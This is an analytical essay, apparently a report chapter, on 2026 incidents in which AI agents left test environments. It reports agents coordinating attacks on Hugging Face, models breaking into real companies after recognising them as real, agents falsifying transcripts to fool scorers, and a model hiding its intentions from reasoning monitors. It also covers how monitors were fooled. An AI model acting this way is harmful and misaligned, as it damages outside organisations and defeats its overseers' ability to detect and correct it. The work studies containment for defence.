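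The agents organised themselves much as the prisoners at Colditz had. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others and made about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents also developed signals such as HOLD and VETO, which worked much like the castle's escape officers. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Others refused to take part, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical".

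This investigation is the best outside evidence about the incident, but it has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay for the work, though it supplied free computing credits and could remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders.

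### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents, across six runs (about one in 23,500), in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

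All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models then used only basic techniques against the organisations they found.

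In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. This happened in four runs. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

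The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July. Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything.

One in 23,500 is better read as a minimum. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, reports that a later review found a fourth incident that Anthropic's first scan had missed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, partly because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards the answer that let them continue. In follow-up experiments, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

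### Nineteen actions with the internet switched on

The hacking exercise in which an agent tried to get malicious code past a volunteer maintainer was part of a larger test by the UK's AISI. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' filters against dangerous hacking switched off. It found 19 actions outside the exercise's limits, in 10 of the runs (8%).

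Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their runs, which puts their average rate below about 7% by the rule for records without breaches.

AISI points out that no agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to, since the institute had given them internet access. The agents broke the limits of the task, which nobody had spelled out. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it assumed their training made that instruction unnecessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds, but other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

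The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself, but its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. The team stopped every run within about an hour.

### Three rates that measure different things

| Record | What happened | Out of | Rate | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Tens of thousands of agents | Roughly 1–4% | Blocked, until agents got through |
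| Anthropic | 6 runs broke into real systems | 141,006 runs | At least 1 in 23,500 | Left open by mistake in some runs |
| AISI | 10 runs included out-of-bounds actions | 122 runs | 8% | Deliberately on |

Anthropic's rate was about 2,000 times lower than AISI's, but the two rates measure different things, so they can't show that Anthropic's containment was 2,000 times better. The chance that an agent attacks an outside system in a given run is the chance that it has a way out, multiplied by the chance that it then uses it to attack. In AISI's test, agents always had a way out by design. In Anthropic's runs, the chance of having one was unknown and probably small, because most of the environments may have been properly sealed. If the connection was open in only 1% of the 141,006 runs, for example, models attacked real systems in about 1 in 235 of the runs where they could.

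Lemieux and Abouzeid report that when Anthropic recreated the situation in follow-up experiments, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models did so in about 30%. The same sort of behaviour therefore has a rate of four in five if one counts only the runs where the opportunity arose, or one in 23,500 if one counts every run in the archive.

The numerators also differ, because AISI counted any action beyond the exercise, including messages to strangers and failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count might well be close to zero.

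Pooling the two results would give 16 in 141,128, or about 1 in 8,800. That rate would mostly reflect Anthropic having searched more than a thousand times as many runs as AISI, and it would be very different if AISI had run a larger test.

The 700 agents in OpenAI's rate shared tools, credentials and encouragement, so they did not make 700 independent attempts. Counting them as one group that made one successful attempt would be more accurate. The runs at AISI were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The usual 95% confidence interval for 10 in 122, about 4% to 15%, is therefore too narrow.

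None of the three rates measures how likely a sealed environment is to contain an agent. Only OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, and they did so both before and after the repairs. Calculating a failure rate from those cases would require knowing how many comparable environments contained agents that tried equally hard.

### Which guards were outthought

Anthropic's incidents resulted mainly from misconfiguration. Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood what the other had set up, and the models left through an open connection without outwitting anyone. A much less capable model could have left the same way, though it might have done less once outside. The incidents resemble mistaken releases from English prisons, which outnumber escapes by more than ten to one.

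Defenders also missed or underrated alerts, much as the guards at Y-12 and the operators of the American weapon systems had. OpenAI's staff did so with the sightings in late May and the alert of 27 June. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Hugging Face's security system connected the first signs of the attack but did not rate them serious enough to call the on-call team. OpenAI's staff had a better excuse than most, because the agents had been assigned to hack, and an alert about suspicious behaviour is easy to explain away during a hacking test.

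The best evidence that AI agents outthought their defenders is that they found flaws nobody knew about. They found several in the shared package service, including the one that got them back onto the internet after the July repairs. By then, OpenAI's staff had examined the takeover closely and closed the routes they understood, but the new defences lasted only about a day. The message board is another sign, because OpenAI had designed the environments on the assumption that agents in separate runs would not interact.

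A strong team of human hackers could have done most of what the agents did. State hackers also find unknown flaws, and OpenAI's engineers understood the ones the agents found once they looked. The agents benefited from some ordinary carelessness, such as a credential that many environments shared and Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed on the public internet. They also made mistakes, misjudging the scorer and using the shared service so heavily that they crashed it and exposed their activity. Their speed and numbers seem new, with each discovery available to every other agent on the board.

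The causes also depended on each other. If the staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and investigated properly, which would have taken no special insight, the July break-in would probably not have happened, at least not in the same way. But the unknown flaws would have remained, and an agent in a later evaluation might have found them.

Human-versus-human security records were fairly useful here for predicting how defences would fail. Staff misconfigured systems, got used to alarms and overlooked shared weaknesses when the attacker was an AI, just as they do when it is human. Those failures set a minimum breach rate, whatever the adversary. The records would have been less useful for predicting how long the repaired service would last, because that depended on how quickly the attackers could find new flaws.

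### Criminology without a criminal mind

Lemieux and Abouzeid, both of Georgetown University, tested this kind of carry-over more systematically. They collected 18 publicly documented incidents from 2026, including the three above, and examined how well 11 families of criminological theory fitted them. They rated each theory as a fit, a partial fit or a breakdown.

Routine activity theory, from 1979, fitted these incidents well. It holds that a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present, and it takes the offender's motive as given. Later versions add a handler, who restrains the offender, and a place manager, who controls the setting. At OpenAI, the handler, place manager and guardian were all weak. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, the shared service let traffic out, and Hugging Face saw the attack but did not treat it as urgent.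 At AISI, members of the public were effective guardians. The theory is usually taken to imply that blocking one route pushes offenders towards another. Consistent with this, after OpenAI's rebuild of the service erased the agents' message board, they set up a new one within three days.

What happened also fitted theories of how organisations drift into failure, in which each decision looks reasonable at the time and nobody connects the warnings as they accumulate. The first note on OpenAI's shared service came more than seven weeks before the crash.

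Strain theory partly fits these cases. In Robert Merton's 1938 version, people under pressure to reach a goal who have no legitimate way to do so will invent another way. The unsolved ExploitGym tasks seem to fit this pattern closely. But some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when a legitimate solution was available, and nobody has yet compared solvable and unsolvable tasks under the same safeguards.

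The theories that failed were mostly those that require an offender with feelings or social ties. A later form of strain theory explains crime by anger and frustration, which nobody can establish in a language model. Social control theory relies on attachments to family and community. Self-control theory predicts impulsive offenders who want quick results, but the agents in Anthropic's incidents continued for 10 to 34 hours.

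Research on deterrence has found that drug dealers who fear arrest often change how they sell rather than stop. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this with a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised an AI model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions and continued to misbehave. Developers who penalise models for what a monitor finds in their reasoning could therefore make such monitors ineffective, including the one that OpenAI expects would have caught its agents.

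The ratings are weak evidence by themselves. The collection includes only incidents where something went wrong, and after a breach one can nearly always name a guardian who should have prevented it, so routine activity theory could hardly have failed this test. Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the theories are plausible for AI agents, and they say ordinary technical explanations account for much of the same evidence.

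The pattern still fits the original argument. The theories that failed are about the offender, while those that survived are about guards, targets and institutions, which were as human in 2026 as before. We may therefore learn a good deal about defenders from experience with human adversaries, but little about AI offenders.

### What got into the record and what didn't

In all three cases, the testers had deliberately removed protections that ordinary users' models have, because a test of what a model can do is less informative if filters stop it from trying. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The rates in the table would therefore greatly overstate the risk from a model in normal use.

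The testers had also told the models to attack something. The agents left their environments, or went beyond their instructions, while pursuing an assigned task, and Anthropic saw no sign in its incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The record is therefore poor evidence about whether an AI would try to escape unprompted, though it is better evidence about what happens when a persistent agent finds escape useful.

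Detection was probably easier than it would be with an agent hiding from people, which presumably would not have crashed the service. OpenAI's agents did try to conceal what they had done, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

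The number of known cases is almost certainly too low. An incident becomes known only if somebody notices it and somebody discloses it, and people who noticed one did not always disclose it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which OpenAI's agents had taken over. The wiki had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that employees had known about it for weeks.

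On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models in the same type of exercise that had gone wrong for Anthropic. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found agents probing public data providers for weaknesses after ordinary requests had failed. None of the three attempts in May and June succeeded, and Transluce linked two of them to OpenAI's agents. It traced similar behaviour back to early March, well before the first event in OpenAI's timeline.

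By late September, OpenAI was notifying dozens of outside organisations and expected its review of old activity logs to take months. It had also begun publishing notices about misbehaving models, but warned that they do not reflect how often such behaviour occurs. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but on Lemieux and Abouzeid's reading, nearly all the incidents they studied appear to fall outside the state's definition.

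California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws, ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and then misled the public. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem.

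The state alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the most important allegation for estimating a breach rate, but no court has tested it, and the company may have been counting anything from a full break-in to an agent that ignored an instruction. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over details of all the incidents it knew about, which would be needed to determine how many were break-ins.

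## How large the capability gap was in 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did little that a strong team of human hackers could not have done. That suggests another reply to the argument from unequal opponents. The human records may not extrapolate to a vastly superhuman system, but nobody has to contain one yet. If present systems are at most modestly more capable than their guards, the records could still be a reasonable guide to them.

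### What METR found at four companies

The broadest attempt to measure the gap is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how staff used the models. METR concluded that the agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

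The evidence on ability came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of their agents' work. "Motive" here means only that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

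METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring software. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the software with modest effort. But nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR judged that monitors reading them would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR found that the most advanced models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so the human was a more dangerous opponent than a model in this test, mainly because the human could plan in private.

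Events at OpenAI two months later fit METR's judgement fairly well, since the company stopped the evaluation on the day it understood what its agents were doing. However, METR's reassuring finding mostly concerns companies that are already investigating, and OpenAI's staff did badly at the earlier step, taking weeks to start. Both steps matter because the chance of catching a rogue deployment is the chance that somebody investigates multiplied by the chance that investigating is enough to catch it.

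### From "cannot rule out" to "critical"

METR warned in May that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible "in the coming months". On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

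OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had resolved this doubt by 1 September, reporting that Astra met the threshold. This was about seven months after the company released the first model it treated as "high", the level below. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. While working on a set of 20 recently published browser flaws, it found and used two more that were not publicly known.

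Human specialists also find and exploit such flaws, so these results leave Astra within the human range, at least in kind. But if the modest-gap reply is correct, the human record that applies to Astra is probably that of state hackers attacking weaker organisations, where the defenders usually lost, rather than that of ordinary prisoners or amateur hackers.

### Ahead at some tasks and behind at others

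A single number for the gap would be misleading, because AI systems in 2026 were far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had tried for generations to solve this problem about the equations of fluid flow. Yet Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt.

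Models also find software flaws faster than people can check and fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude models to search important software for flaws since April. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, many without that outside check, and knew of 629 patches, or about one for every eight reports.

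Critics give a lower figure. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September, while the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked this criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it partly correct and partly based on a misreading. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

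Some of the backlog may not matter much. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and accepted six, all as low severity. VulnCheck knew of only two Anthropic-discovered flaws that attackers had used. But Anthropic's list also includes flaws in Firecracker and runc, which companies use to isolate untrusted software, and these matter more for containment than their share of the list suggests.

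METR's results help explain the pattern. Agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting a program or finding a flaw, and much worse on tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an adversary. An escape needs both kinds of skill. An agent attacking a barrier learns at once whether an attempt has worked and can improve on the next one, but it gets no such signal when a guard becomes suspicious. Present systems are therefore probably better at getting out than at staying hidden afterwards, as OpenAI's agents showed when they crashed the service they depended on.

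Prison escapers are also bad at staying hidden, and the police catch most of them within days. But an AI agent that copies itself to outside computers, or does serious damage within hours, has less need to stay hidden for long. An agent's weak stealth therefore protects defenders only if somebody responds quickly.

### AI systems as guards

The gap that matters is between an AI system and the whole defence, which in 2026 includes other AI systems as well as people. According to 日本時事新聞, automated monitors at OpenAI now check all the output of the company's frontier models during research, and they alert the security team and stop the job if a model reaches the internet. Software companies also use AI to fix their products. Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release had included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several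 times faster than before.

Help from AI could keep the gap small even as models improve, because both sides can use each advance. There are three reasons to doubt that it will.

An AI guard may be less capable than the model it watches, because a developer's newest model is usually stronger than the older models that could guard it. The guard's job is easier in some respects, since it can read the other model's reasoning and only has to notice that something is wrong, while the contained model has to solve its task and hide its intentions in the same text. The guard loses this advantage if the reasoning becomes unreadable or dishonest.

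A developer could instead use a second copy of the newest model as the guard. The copy is just as capable, but it may have the same blind spots, or let the original through for the same bad reasons. Suppose each of two monitors misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, they both miss 1% of attacks. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared fault, the beta-factor model gives

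0.5 × 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.1)² ≈ 5%

so the second monitor only halves the number of missed attacks. Nobody has published a good estimate of the shared fraction for real AI monitors. Shared origins did not prevent detection when Anthropic's Claude confirmed a student's suspicions about the Mythos 5 agent's code, but the chatbot was answering a direct question about code that a person already suspected.

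The best-documented problem is that developers don't always use the defences they have. OpenAI believes the safeguards its products had in July would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had switched them off for the test. Monitoring is also resource-intensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a substantial overhead from the company's new controls, which gives any developer in a hurry a reason to cut back on them.

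People can also slow down an AI defence. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. eWeek reports that staff must halt a process if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If that rule was already in force, they far exceeded the limit. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds once a person or system orders it to stop.

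Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck in defensive work. By October, the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. An AI defence that waits for human approval works at human speed, while an attacker doesn't have to wait for approval. Removing the human would close that gap, but would require trusting the AI defence completely.

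### Testing containment with the strongest model at hand

A developer that doubts the human records can instead ask its own best model to try to break out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained the company's approach on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞, teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet or get past the boundaries of the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models found ways through.

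Ordering the newest model to escape provides much better evidence than a record of human attackers, because it tests the actual barrier against the actual kind of opponent and the developer can repeat it thousands of times. It also tests the barrier directly, which merely watching the model's behaviour does not. The model serves, in effect, as the design basis threat, the attacker that the defence must be able to beat, and the developer updates that threat with every generation.

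The result still depends on the model doing its best. A system could find a flaw and not report it, so that it could use it to escape later. Testers can hide a few known flaws in the environment and check that the model finds them, but a capable model might report only the flaws that humans could find. METR's finding that agents were poor at stealth makes this strategy unlikely for the models of early 2026, but it is weaker evidence about later models.

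Even an honest search is incomplete, but engineers have a standard way to estimate what it missed. Suppose two teams of agents search separately for holes. One finds 30, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The first team found 15 of the second team's 20, or 75%, so it probably found about 75% of all the holes. That puts the total at about 40, and the teams have found 35 between them, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the searches were independent. Two teams built from the same model will tend to find and miss the same holes, so the true number left would probably be higher. The remaining holes are also the hardest for current models to find, and a better model might start with them.

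OpenAI has also tested how models behave of their own accord. It added bait to the hardest ExploitGym tasks by including security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the bait in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. This is good news if it reflects how Astra behaves elsewhere. But OpenAI designed the test around a well-known incident, and a model that recognised the bait would have produced the same result.

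A clean record in such tests therefore shows only how the models tested so far behaved in the test. A more capable model might be able to do more, and the same model might act differently when the opportunity looked real. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let some staff use a new model built for long tasks, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, and the company suspended access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues more generally that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes rigorous safety arguments harder than in aviation or nuclear power.

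Until recently, developers mostly ran these tests themselves. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside groups would work inside the company to examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. That should make the results more credible, though outsiders find the next model just as hard to predict.

### How long a security record stays valid

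Nuclear regulators can test a plant every three years because human attackers change slowly, but AI systems change quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, Anthropic reports that scores rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

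The first of these jumps multiplied the odds of success by almost nine. Suppose a developer has shown that its current model has a 1% chance of getting through a barrier. The table gives the chance for later models if each one doubles its predecessor's odds of a breach, or multiplies them by the same factor as that jump.

| Model | Odds double each time | Odds rise 8.6-fold each time |
|---|---|---|
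| Tested model | 1% | 1% |
| Next model | 2% | 8% |
| Second model after | 4% | 43% |
| Third model after | 7% | 86% |

Nobody knows which column is more accurate. It is also unclear whether either applies to real barriers, because hacking exercises consist of puzzles with known solutions and a well-built barrier may have none. But if the right-hand column is even roughly correct, a good record would be nearly worthless after two new models. OpenAI's experience gives some support to this pessimistic view. The company strengthened its containment after July, and Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades had already proved insufficient by September.

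Optimists can point to the same episode, in which OpenAI took 55 days in the spring and summer to recognise what its agents were doing outside, while its monitors needed 15 minutes in September. An improvement that large is unlikely to be only luck, although the two cases are not closely comparable, since the September agent did far less and may not have tried to hide. Defenders also decide when to introduce a stronger model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it improved its protections, and a developer can keep the gap modest for as long as it is willing to wait for its protections to catch up.

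OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI has an interest in persuading governments to act quickly and buy AI for defence, but a brief window fits METR's warning and the speed at which Astra reached the critical level.

The reply that the gap is modest was therefore reasonable for most of the systems METR studied in early 2026, but is already doubtful for hacking by the strongest models since then. It has to be checked again for each new model. A developer cannot test a model's ability to escape before the model exists, so the first test takes place inside a barrier that only weaker models have attacked. Testing partly trained versions would make the increase in capability between tests smaller, and would help most if the developer stopped training whenever one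 of them escaped.
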